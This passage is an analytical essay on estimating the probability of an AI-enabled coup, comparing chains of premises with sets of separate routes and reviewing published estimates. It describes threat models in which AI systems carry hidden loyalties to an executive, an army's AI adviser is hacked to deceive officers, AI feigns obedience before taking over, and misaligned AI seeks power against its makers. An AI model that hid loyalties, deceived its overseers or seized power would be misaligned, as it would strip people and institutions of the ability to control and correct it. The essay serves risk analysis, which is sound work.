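# Estimating the risk of an AI-enabled coup: one chain of premises or several separate routes

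## AI-enabled coups and the two ways to model their probability

A coup is an illegal seizure of control over a state, usually by people who already hold some power within it. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that this could happen even in established democracies, where coups have been rare. One way to estimate the probability of an AI-enabled coup is to list everything that must go right for the plotters and multiply their probabilities. Another is to list the different ways the plotters could succeed and estimate the probability that at least one works. The two methods can give quite different estimates even when they start from much the same beliefs.

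### Military coups and executive coups

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson distinguishes two types of coup. In a military coup, officers (usually senior ones, since they already have the authority to give the orders) send troops to take over important buildings, intimidate people who might resist, and announce over the radio that they are in charge. This happened in Chile in 1973. As *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recounts, Salvador Allende's coalition won 44 percent of the vote in the congressional elections that March. In September the military overthrew him and ended 46 years of democratic rule, and he could do little to stop the soldiers from defecting.

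In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, the plotter already heads the state and removes the checks on the office by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changing the law to give himself more power. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Such a coup has no obvious date, because people can disagree about when the last real check disappeared, and even about whether it has.

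A military coup can succeed with very few soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors cite the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson takes his explanation from *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades, so each wants to end up on the winning side and acts according to what he expects the rest to do. Before the coup, everyone expects the army to back the government, and that expectation keeps even those who hate the government in line. The plotters have to convince the army that they have already won. This is why they try to seize the radio station, and why some of them call the top commanders into a room, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A minority can win even if most of the army would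 have preferred the old government, because the majority has no safe way to find out that it is one.

So the plotters need a few people to help actively and many more to stay passive, and both are hard to get in a mature democracy. Davidson points out that American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too, which makes an illegal order very unlikely to start the kind of cascade Singh describes.

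Seizing power is also not enough to keep it. Davidson mentions a case in Ghana in which officers who had taken power eventually gave it back to a more democratic government, because too much of society was unhappy with how they ran the country and would not cooperate. An executive coup depends on cooperation for even longer. Its leader needs officials to carry out his policies and supporters to defend them, and he has to offer both groups an ideology or justification they can accept.

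### What AI would change

Advanced AI could take over the work of the people whose cooperation a coup plotter now needs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, but would no longer need one if AI that obeyed him performed the state's key functions.

Soldiers are the clearest case. If robots and drones can fully replace them, whether the military would obey an illegal order depends on how somebody configured the machines. Davidson told AXRP that it could be enough for 10% of the systems to be loyal to the plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, which applies Singh's reasoning about battalions to robots.

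Officials matter because they can refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues give the example of the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. An AI system in the same job might comply. Strikes and civil disobedience work because the country needs the people taking part, so they could also lose their force if AI systems can replace those people.

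Engineers are the group that people tend to overlook. Filan asked Davidson why arms manufacturers, who after all have the weapons, do not stage coups themselves. Davidson's answer was that they lack soldiers to use the weapons, and that several rival suppliers would have to collude. AI could remove both obstacles if one company's systems designed and controlled most of a country's military equipment. It could also remove the company's own staff from the picture. A firm that wanted to build something treacherous today would need many employees to work on it, and any of them might talk. Davidson therefore adds a "corporate coup" to his two types, in which the leaders of an AI company take over the state, though he calls the idea more speculative because history offers so little to go on. (The nearest precedents are the rich American fruit companies that meddled in the governments of much poorer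 countries.)

Even so, a plotter could not necessarily rely on military AI. Davidson and colleagues think an army is less likely to field AI trained to take part in coups than AI that never encountered a coup in training. AI without that training might not obey an order to surround the parliament. A would-be dictator would have to work out which systems would support him, much as earlier ones had to sound out colonels.

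### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues organise their account around three risk factors, which are circumstances that make a coup more likely but are not ways to carry one out.

A singular loyalty is an open one, in which an AI system's makers or owners have built it to obey one leader above the law or the institution it serves. This could happen without a plot. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict.

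A secretly loyal AI system has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve the institution. The authors think the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company. Once the company's internal AI systems are secretly loyal, the executive can have them build the same loyalty into each new generation, until one of the later systems is deployed in the armed forces. In April 2025 the authors thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed, because the deception that developers had trained into models was still basic and easy to discover. They worry about what happens once AI does most of the work of developing AI, with few humans watching.

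Exclusive access means a few people control AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. If everyone had the same AI advisers and hacking tools, rival groups could keep each other in check. The authors expect the number of leading AI developers to shrink as costs rise. They also expect access within each developer to narrow, because companies will hold back their most dangerous capabilities and automated research needs fewer researchers.

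*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe. An account of a pathway to catastrophe must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail. Coup risk calls for a similar distinction between a risk factor and a route, which is a complete sequence of steps that ends with somebody new in control of the state. If a president has military AI that puts his orders first, that is a risk factor. It becomes part of a route if he orders the AI to clear protesters from the capital, the courts and the remaining human soldiers fail to stop him, and he then dissolves the legislature. The probability of a coup can be assigned only to a complete route.

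All three risk factors depend on AI "much more advanced" than the systems of April 2025. Davidson and colleagues mean AI that outperforms top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They also assume that it would be cheap enough to run in enormous numbers. To estimate how many copies could run, they take an estimate that the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second by 2030 and divide it by estimates for the human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI is by then as efficient as the brain, which is a large assumption, the result is between a million and ten billion copies working at human speed.

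AI has improved a lot since then, and some writers think that part of the danger has already arrived. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site), argues that once rival and openly available models match the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos, a much smaller group will be able to cause targeted political disruption at an opportune moment. This seems plausible, but a group that can shut down a capital's computers for a day still lacks the soldiers and officials it needs to govern afterwards. Forethought's report is mainly about AI replacing those people.

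Davidson and colleagues also explicitly make no claim about how many people in powerful positions would want to seize a state, and no advance in AI will fill that gap. They even think the most plausible plotter starts out seeking something much more modest. Anyone turning their account into a probability has to get that number from elsewhere.

### Chains and routes

A conjunctive model is one in which the event happens only if every premise in a list holds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI-enabled coup needs three things. Call it A that someone builds AI good enough to stand in for soldiers and officials, B that a small group gains control of it, and C that the group uses it to take over a state. The probability of all three is

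P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The second and third terms are conditional probabilities, meaning each is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. If every term is 50%, then 500 out of 1,000 imagined futures contain the AI. A small group controls it in 250 of those, and the group takes control of the state in 125 of those, which gives a probability of 12.5%.

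It is easy to forget the word "given" and multiply the wrong probabilities. In this example, the probability of B as seen from today, before anyone knows whether the AI will exist, is 25%, and the probability of C is 12.5%. Multiplying 50%, 25% and 12.5% gives about 1.6%, an eighth of the correct figure, because it counts the chance that the AI never arrives three times and the chance that the plotters never get hold of it twice.

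A disjunctive model is one in which any one of several routes is enough for the event. Here the easy way to calculate is backwards. There is no coup only if every route fails, so if the routes have probabilities p1, p2 and p3, and if they are independent (learning how one of them turned out would tell you nothing about the others), the probability of a coup by at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)

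If there are three independent routes to a coup, each as likely as the chain above, then each fails with probability 87.5%. All three fail with probability 67%, so the probability of a coup is 33%. Adding the three probabilities would give 37.5%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures in which two routes succeed, such as one where the president has a loyal drone army and an AI company has a working back door into the same army.

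The routes to a coup are plainly not independent. They all need advanced AI to exist, and in futures where this shared condition fails, they all fail together. So if each of the three routes has a 12.5% chance, 33% is too high an estimate of the chance that at least one succeeds.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives limits that hold whether or not the conditions or routes are independent. The total probability in a conjunctive model can't be higher than the probability of any single condition, and the total in a disjunctive model can't be lower than the probability of any single route. Adding a premise to a chain therefore lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, while adding a route to a list raises it or leaves it unchanged. Two equally thorough and well-informed people can reach very different estimates just because one keeps looking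 for more conditions that would have to be true and the other keeps looking for more ways a coup could happen.

The entry's examples come from the neighbouring debate about AI systems that seize power for themselves. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats that risk as the intersection of six conditions, all of which must hold. Nate Soares, a researcher who is much more pessimistic about AI, treats it as a union, in which any one of several conditions is enough for disaster. According to the entry, both kinds of model are simplifications, since a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone.

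Coups look like a mixture of the two models. Singular and secret loyalties each lead to a coup only if governments or armies deploy the loyal systems, so those routes are chains of conditions. Exclusive access is a separate route that does not need that step, because a group with a large enough lead might build its own weapons in secret. All three routes require that the AI exists. When Filan asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson used both models. He multiplied a couple of uncertain steps to get roughly 10%, then wondered whether he should add the company's route to the president's. The remaining questions are which model fits coups better and how much the choice changes the estimate.

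## Fixing the event and reading the published estimates

Davidson estimated the risk for the United States at roughly 10%, but he and Filan did not say by what date the coup would have to happen or how long the plotter would have to stay in power. The published estimates differ in which country they cover, who the plotter is, how long a period they span, whether a failed attempt counts, and what the estimator assumes about AI. A reader has to know all five to compare Davidson's number with anyone else's.

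### Five things to fix

The risk depends on the country. Davidson told AXRP that China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup in the long run, since their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps. He gave no number for either country. He also said that an executive coup in China might just cement the existing system, so it is not obvious that it should count as a coup. An estimate for "at least one country in the world" has to be at least as high as an estimate for the United States alone, and it could easily be several times higher.

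Definitions also leave out some plotters. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a dataset of coups that other researchers have since used for forecasting. Powell, who keeps the dataset up to date, defines a coup on its page as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. The two plotters in Davidson's answer would not appear in the data, because the head of an AI company is outside the state and a president cannot unseat himself.

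The period an estimate covers is easy to overlook. Ward and Beger (2017), in *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, used statistical models to forecast the risk of a coup attempt in 161 countries, and put the risk for the United States at about 2%. That is much lower than 10%, but it covers a single year. If the risk were 2% every year and independent across years, the chance of at least one attempt would pass 10% in the sixth year and reach about 18% after ten.

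Ward and Beger also forecast coup attempts, many of which fail. They gave Turkey a 10% chance of an attempt in 2017, made up of a 4% chance of a successful coup and a 6% chance of a failed one. Powell treats a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. That rule is sensible for counting military coups, but most of the worry about AI-enabled coups is that the new ruler might never have to give up power.

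The estimator's assumptions can change the number just as much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI good enough for a coup will exist by 2040, and that a coup is impossible without it. For them, a 10% chance of a coup by 2040 is equivalent to a 20% chance if such AI exists by then. Davidson and colleagues point out that somebody might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to be obedient, and rule for a while until the AI seizes power. An estimate that assumes no AI takeover excludes that coup.

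### Davidson's 10%

Davidson gave his estimate of 10% in August 2025. He called it "very made up" and said it was roughly the same as his probability of a takeover by AI. Filan then asked why it wasn't higher or lower.

Davidson started with what he thought was fairly likely. A very small number of companies would develop superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The government could gain a lot of control over how they used it, because it has a monopoly on force and a national security apparatus. If the government did not step in, power would stay concentrated in the companies, where there are few effective checks on chief executives. He also thought chief executives would quite probably use their AI to get a bit more power for themselves. As an example, he said Elon Musk was altering the prompts of the chatbot Grok to make it promote political views Musk liked.

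Davidson thought the next parts were no more than 50% likely. A company executive would have to decide to do something egregious, such as building a secret loyalty into the company's AI. The executive might be unwilling to go that far, or the world might have recognized the danger by then and introduced checks that make it hard. The plan would also have to work. The loyalty would have to spread from the company's own AI into military equipment, and the executive would have to be very confident that the AI was not secretly pursuing its own goals. Davidson suggested 40% for each of two such steps.

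Two steps at 40% give 16%. To get from there to 10%, the fairly likely steps need a combined probability of about 63%, such as four steps at 89% each. Davidson did not do this calculation and may have been talking in round numbers, but it shows how much his estimate depends on how many hard steps he happened to think of. A third hard step at 40% would have reduced the total to 4%.

While explaining this, Davidson said that maybe the number should be higher, because there is a route through the company and a route through the executive branch, and perhaps he should add them up. He had switched from a conjunctive model to a disjunctive one partway through his answer.

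The change matters more than Davidson suggested, because both of his hard steps belong to the company route. A company head has to create a secret loyalty and get it into the armed forces unnoticed, but a president doesn't have to do either. Davidson had said earlier in the interview that a president could do everything in plain sight, claiming legitimate reasons, with no risk of getting caught. So the 16% is an estimate of two steps in a company coup, and Davidson never gave a number for the president's route. If that route is also 10% likely, the total is between 10% and 20%, depending on how much the two routes overlap. If the president's route is likelier because it lacks the technical hurdle, the total could be above 20%.

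### The AI Futures Project's 2% to 20%

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenarios, published a story in which the head of a leading AI company makes its systems secretly loyal to himself and rules from behind a powerless president. Team members' guesses for the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, conditional on avoiding an AI takeover, ranged from 2% to 20%. They added that the probability "becomes larger" if seizures of power by a cabal of several people also count, but they published no figure for this broader event, which is closer to an AI-enabled coup as Davidson and colleagues define it. The range also excludes heads of state, though the team considers them plausible plotters.

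The tenfold range also reflects disagreement between colleagues who wrote a scenario together, not one person's margin of error. Their event is bigger than Davidson's, since the team introduces its guesses by talking about somebody effectively becoming dictator of the world.

To compare the two estimates, one has to remove the condition that no AI takeover occurs. For somebody who shares Davidson's 10% for AI takeover, this means multiplying the range by 0.9, which gives 1.8% to 18%. Somebody who thinks AI takeover is 70% likely gets 0.6% to 6%. This assumes that a pessimist and an optimist about AI takeover should start from the same conditional number, and the team gives a reason to doubt it. If it is difficult to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, the world might avoid takeover only through a government-coordinated slowdown. The government would then be watching the companies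 closely, and the team thinks a chief executive would be less likely to succeed in a coup. If it is easy, companies get obedient AI without that supervision. A pessimist should therefore expect government supervision in most futures without an AI takeover, and choose a lower conditional number.

The story also assumes that the AI has the goals its developers intended, that nobody can confidently check what those goals are, that one company and one country have a commanding lead, and that the chief executive is hungry for power. The team acknowledges a tension between the first two, because it is hard to be sure of giving AI the right goals if nobody can tell what its goals are. The 2% to 20% range is not conditional on these assumptions, so multiplying it by the probability of each would count the same doubts twice.

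One reader who replied to the story was much more sceptical. The reader thought the head of an AI company was very unlikely to become world dictator without a secretly loyal AI. The AI in the story quietly sabotages the chief executive's rivals and tilts social media in his favour. The reader guessed, with low confidence, that this manipulation could change the probability by a Bayes factor of at most ten, which means multiplying the odds by no more than ten. A starting probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, would then rise to at most about 1%, and a starting probability of 1% to at most about 9%. The reader did not give a starting probability, so the reply limits the increase but does not estimate the risk.

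The reader argued that many people already push hard for different candidates, and that it is difficult to shift the balance much without the losers noticing. For comparison, the reader doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power by adjusting its feed. Others replied that the AI would be millions of copies working together, and that a famous chief executive starts with a much better chance than a random person.

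The reader changed their mind for a different reason. They had assumed that the AI was only somewhat better than humans at politics, until somebody pointed out that in *AI 2027* it is wildly better. The reader then agreed that manipulation by such an AI would be more than 50% likely to succeed. Most of the disagreement had been about how capable the AI was, which neither side had specified at the start.

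### What past coups can tell us

Taylor (2016), in *Map*, counted around 475 coup attempts since 1950 from Powell and Thyne's data, or about seven a year. Attempts have become rarer, and Ward and Beger give an average of two to four a year since 2001. They are also concentrated in particular countries. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* says roughly half of countries have had at least one coup since 1950. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* concludes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship.

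One can turn "almost never" into a rough number. Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 mature democracies went 60 years without a successful military coup, which makes 1,200 country-years. A common rule of thumb says that the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no events is three divided by the number of trials. Here that is 0.25% a year, or a little under 4% over 15 years. The result depends on which countries are in the group. Chile had been a democracy for decades before its 1973 coup, and including it would raise the count from zero to one.

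Ward and Beger's estimate of 2% a year for the United States is eight times that ceiling and looks too high. Their models predicted about five attempts across 161 countries in 2017, an average of 3% per country, so their estimate for the United States is not far below average. They attribute it to US infant mortality, which is higher than in other developed countries, and say their total is probably on the high side. If the true risk had been 2% in every year from 1950 to 2016, there would have been about a three in four chance of at least one attempt.

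This evidence does little to rule out a high risk of an AI-enabled coup. Military coups are rare in mature democracies largely because soldiers refuse to take part, so their rarity is poor evidence about coups that use obedient machines instead. The data also leave out coups by company heads and sitting presidents, which Powell's definition excludes.

Executive coups have a worse record, even without AI. The V-Dem Institute (2026), which measures democracy, found that the United States' score on its Liberal Democracy Index had fallen by 24% within a year and that its rank had dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Its researchers describe a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index for 2025 is less bleak. According to a summary by Democracy Without Borders, the number of full and flawed democracies rose from 77 to 80, and full democracies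 remained highly stable. The LSE study, which covers 150 countries over four decades, also found that rapid changes in political and economic conditions predict coups more reliably than long-run levels do. If AI transforms the economy within a few years, a long history of stability may be less reassuring.

Past coup frequencies are still useful for futures without advanced AI, where they suggest that the risk of a successful military coup in the United States would be very small. Anyone who puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup at 10% therefore has to attribute nearly all of that risk to changes AI brings.

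### A survey from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest to a 2026 forecast. It reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June. The survey asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit will class as authoritarian by 2040, but did not ask about coups. China and Russia are classed that way now, and the median expert and the median superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same.

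The answer changed when the institute asked experts to assume rapid AI progress by 2030, meaning AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The median expert then gave roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would, bringing the total to five or more.

If each of the eight democracies had the same risk, independently of the others, a 12% risk for each would give almost exactly the experts' two medians. Without independence, the average risk must still be at least about 7%, if the two medians are treated as one consistent forecast. Davidson's 10% is similar, but that doesn't mean much, because the survey question covers any cause of authoritarian rule, including elected leaders who gradually dismantle democracy without help from AI, and the risk in the United States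 may differ from the average.

| Estimate | Country and plotter | Period | Attempt or success | What it assumes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, on AXRP | United States; a company head or the executive | None given | Success | No stated condition | About 10%, perhaps higher |
| AI Futures Project | The world; one company head | None given | Success | No AI takeover | 2% to 20% |
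| Sceptical reader of that story | The world; one company head | None given | Success | AI only somewhat better than humans at politics | A very small, unstated starting probability, with the odds raised at most tenfold |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Two of the eight largest democracies; anyone | By 2040 | Authoritarian classification | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | About 25% |
| Ward and Beger | United States; mainly the military or other state elites | 2017 | Attempt | Nothing about AI | About 2% |

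Comparing a chain of premises with a set of separate routes requires using both to estimate the same event. A workable definition is any person or small group using advanced AI to take illegitimate control of the US federal government by the end of 2040 and keeping it for at least a year. The estimate is unconditional, so it accounts for the chance that sufficiently capable AI never arrives and the chance that AI takes over before any human plotter does.

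## Writing the risk as one chain of premises

In Davidson's three-step version of the chain leading to an AI-enabled coup, humanity develops superhuman AI, a small group controls it, and the AI seizes power for the group. He presented it alongside an equally short account of AI takeover, in which humanity develops superhuman AI, the AI is misaligned (it has goals its developers did not intend) and seeks power, and it seizes power for itself. The two accounts begin the same way and end almost the same way, but differ in the middle, where a coup requires AI that obeys a few people rather than AI that disobeys people.

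Three steps are easy to remember but hard to estimate, because the last one covers the group's decision to try, the weapons or political control it would need, the people who might stop it, and whether it could hold on to power afterwards. The short account of AI takeover has the same problem, and Carlsmith's version deals with it by using more steps.

### Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) gave each of six premises a probability conditional on all the earlier ones. All six have to come true by 2070. The last column below shows how many of 1,000 imagined futures remain after each premise.

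| Premise | Probability | Futures remaining |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would involve | 65% | 650 |
| There are strong incentives to build such AI | 80% | 520 |
| It is much harder to build a version that would never seek power in unintended ways than a version that would, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
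| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 135 |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 54 |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 51 |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the premises are more informative than the total. He gave a 20% chance that there would be no strong incentive, because companies might get what they want from collections of specialised systems that don't plan or think about power. He gave a 35% chance that the trillion-dollar damage would not happen, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and give people time to react. He also saw a very large difference between a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and the end of human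 control.

Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using the highest figure he found reasonable for each premise gave about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new figures for the individual premises. He could have doubled his estimate without changing his mind very much about any single premise. If the first five probabilities each rise by about a seventh, so that 65% becomes 74%, 80% becomes 91% and 40% becomes 46%, the product is 10%.

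Other writers have used his argument as a template. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has an appendix matching its claims to Carlsmith's premises, which are closely related but not identical. The review claims that the relevant AI will arrive "in the not-too-distant future", whereas Carlsmith uses 2070. It also claims that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Because of small changes like these, Carlsmith's 65% can't simply be copied into the newer list.

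Copying Carlsmith's numbers would make even less sense for coups, because his total covers only AI that seeks power against its makers' wishes. He deliberately excludes other risks, such as AI that empowers human actors in the wrong ways.

### Six premises for a coup

For a seizure of the US federal government by the end of 2040 that lasts at least a year, a chain like Carlsmith's could look like this, with each premise conditional on the ones above it:

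1. AI surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power.
2. A few people control that AI.
3. At least one of them is willing to use it to take power illegitimately.
4. The plotters gain a means of force or of political control.
5. Safeguards and opponents fail to stop them.
6. The plotters stay in power for at least a year.

Replacing soldiers would require cheap robots as well as cheap AI. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough 2025 estimate that running a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1.

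Every AI-enabled coup needs some version of the premise that AI surpasses experts, but the routes differ in how capable the AI must be. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, the army is still mostly human and relies on a single AI system for strategic advice. A few officers with access to the best hacking AI break into the adviser and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. This coup needs superhuman hacking and a persuasive adviser, but not robots or new weapons. If the premise is that AI surpasses experts in every field, the estimate therefore excludes this scenario.

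Plotters have about eight years to act if the AI arrives in 2032, but only about one if it arrives in late 2039. Someone who expects a late arrival should therefore give lower probabilities to the later premises as well.

The premise that a few people control the AI is best read as saying that they control enough AI to attempt a coup. This could happen in several ways. One company might get far ahead, and its chief executive might keep everyone else away from its best systems. A government might merge AI development into a single national project, which a US congressional commission had already called for when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Even if several companies sold equally good AI to anyone, a president whose drones obeyed his illegal orders would control enough AI to attempt a coup. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is significantly higher with one leading project but still serious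 with several. Almost every AI-enabled coup needs the premise in this form, because a seizure of power by millions of people would be a revolution rather than a coup.

Whether anyone is willing depends partly on what they think they can get away with. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that military coups have historically been common when people could get away with them. He and his co-authors also think many potential plotters may be opportunists who would act only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. The number of executives and politicians who want to be dictators today is probably a poor guide to this premise, which is about people who already control extremely powerful AI. A larger group is more likely to include someone willing. If five people control the AI, and each has an independent 5% chance of being willing, there is about a 23% chance that at least one is. But a larger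 group also contains more people who could object.

Every coup needs a willing plotter, but that person may gain the means to stage one before wanting to. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves runs a centralised national AI project and makes its systems secretly loyal to himself because he fears what Pentagon officials will do with his technology. Much later, when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

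An estimator can put willingness before means without changing the result, as long as both probabilities follow the same order. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody is willing, and a 40% chance that a willing person gains the means. The probability of both is 12%. Now take the other order, and suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody gains the means, whether or not they are willing, and a 60% chance that a person who has the means is willing to use them. The probability of both is again 12%. Taking one number from each calculation gives the wrong answer. Multiplying 30% by 20% gives 6%, half the correct figure, and multiplying 60% by 40% gives 24%, double the correct figure.

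The premise about means combines more separate possibilities than any other premise in this chain. The plotters could give orders to military AI that the army openly deployed, use AI that is secretly loyal to them, hack the army's AI, or secretly build their own force. They could also use AI strategists and propagandists to become so politically dominant that they hardly need force. A coup needs at least one of these, but no particular one. Someone who pictures only secretly loyal drones when estimating the probability of this premise will probably set it too low.

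Safeguards are easy to count twice. If an audit finds a secret loyalty before the army buys the drones, the plotter never gains the means. An estimator who lowers the probability of the fourth premise for this reason should not also lower the fifth because of the same audit. Estimators can avoid double counting by putting safeguards that act before the plotters have the means under the fourth premise, and those that act afterwards under the fifth. Courts, remaining human soldiers, rival AI companies and strikes would mostly belong under the fifth. Every successful coup needs its opponents to fail, though they might not resist. In a scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state has so much influence over public opinion that he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition.

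The last premise would matter much less under Powell's seven-day rule, but it would still distinguish between kinds of coup. Davidson and colleagues think that AI could let a ruler replace even his closest allies and potentially stay in power indefinitely. A group that took over by deceiving a human army would still need that army the next day, when the soldiers might have discovered the deception.

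This makes the last premise hard to estimate with a single number. Suppose plotters have gained the means in 100 futures, half of them with robots and half with a deceived human army. Opponents fail in 40 of the 50 robot futures but only 10 of the 50 human-army futures. Once opponents have failed, a robot coup lasts a year 90% of the time and a human-army coup 40% of the time. The coup therefore lasts in 36 robot futures and 4 human-army futures, or 40 altogether. An estimator who remembers the original even split might average 90% and 40%, use 65% for the last premise, and conclude that the coup lasts in 32.5 futures. The correct conditional probability is 80%, because most of the human-army coups have already failed by then.

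### Reasons to use a chain

When two people disagree about the overall probability, a chain can show which premises they disagree about. Open Philanthropy, the funder Carlsmith worked for, asked a number of people to review his draft. He published their responses in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with a table of each reviewer's probabilities and main objections. The reviewers included a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, who would probably know about different parts of the argument.

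People can also disagree about the premises while giving the same total. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will surpass top experts in time and a 50% chance of a coup if it does, while another puts these chances at 90% and about 5.6%. Both would estimate the probability of a coup at about 5%. If the AI arrives, the first person's estimate should rise to 50%, while the second person's should hardly change. The argument about the AI Futures Project's story was of this kind, since most of it turned out to be about how capable the AI was.

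Chains also make it harder to mistake a vivid story for a likely one. In the story about Reeves, each event makes the next seem natural, but seven things have to happen. The government has to centralise AI development, put him in charge with very broad authority, and let him replace its human researchers with AI that answers only to him. Outside testers have to miss the hidden loyalties, the army has to deploy his systems widely, the president has to provoke him, and he has to decide to act. If each were 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story would be 21% likely. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts.

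Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which seemed to him like "a very specific way things could go". He also warned that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. Davidson's three steps could have this problem, as could his 10% estimate for the United States before Filan asked him to explain it.

A chain also helps to identify the conditions that all plotters share. One is that the AI exists. Control by a few people is nearly shared, although a president could control the relevant AI in a world where no company executive did. Defeating opponents and staying in power are not shared in this sense, because each plotter has to do both in their own way, and one plotter's failure need not stop another from succeeding.

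### What the wording leaves out

The main weakness of a chain is that a premise worded with one scenario in mind implicitly excludes the others from the estimate. Carlsmith recognised that this made his 5% a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe he was studying. Somebody might build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive to, or deploy it by accident even though deployment did not look attractive. AI that did not meet his definition might also seek power. He thought he would add a percentage point or two to cover such cases.

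For a coup, the routes the chain leaves out could carry more risk than the one it includes. Suppose the fourth premise were that an AI company's secretly loyal systems get into the armed forces. The chain would describe a coup by a chief executive quite well, but it would leave out a president who ordered military AI to break the law, officers who hacked it, and a company that built its own drones. The multiplication would not reveal the gap, because every number could be reasonable and the product could be correct for the event the premises describe.

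One way to find gaps is to suppose each premise false in turn and ask whether an AI-enabled coup could still happen. The premise that secretly loyal AI gets into the armed forces is too narrow, because a president could have openly loyal AI there instead. The premise that some AI surpasses human experts at something relevant to seizing power can stay, because it is hard to see how an AI-enabled coup could happen otherwise.

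One can fix this by using broader words, as the six-premise chain does with "a means of force or of political control", but that makes disagreements harder to spot. Two people could both give that premise 40%, one thinking of drones and the other of propaganda, and never discover that they disagree. They would probably also want different safeguards. Carlsmith noted the same trade-off, saying that more precise premises would make disagreement easier but that too much precision could artificially narrow the scenarios under discussion. For coups, one can avoid much of this trade-off by stating a single shared premise about the AI's existence and giving each means of taking power its own, more precise chain.

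## Testing the chain for the multiple-stage fallacy

Even if all six premises of the coup chain are well worded, slightly underestimating the probability of each can make their product far too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks it is so hard to avoid that people should not estimate probabilities by multiplying a chain of premises at all.

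### Silver's six stages

His main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the website FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver said Trump would have to survive: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. The closing lines of Silver's column, reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), explain that a 50% chance at each stage gives 2%. The exact figure is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

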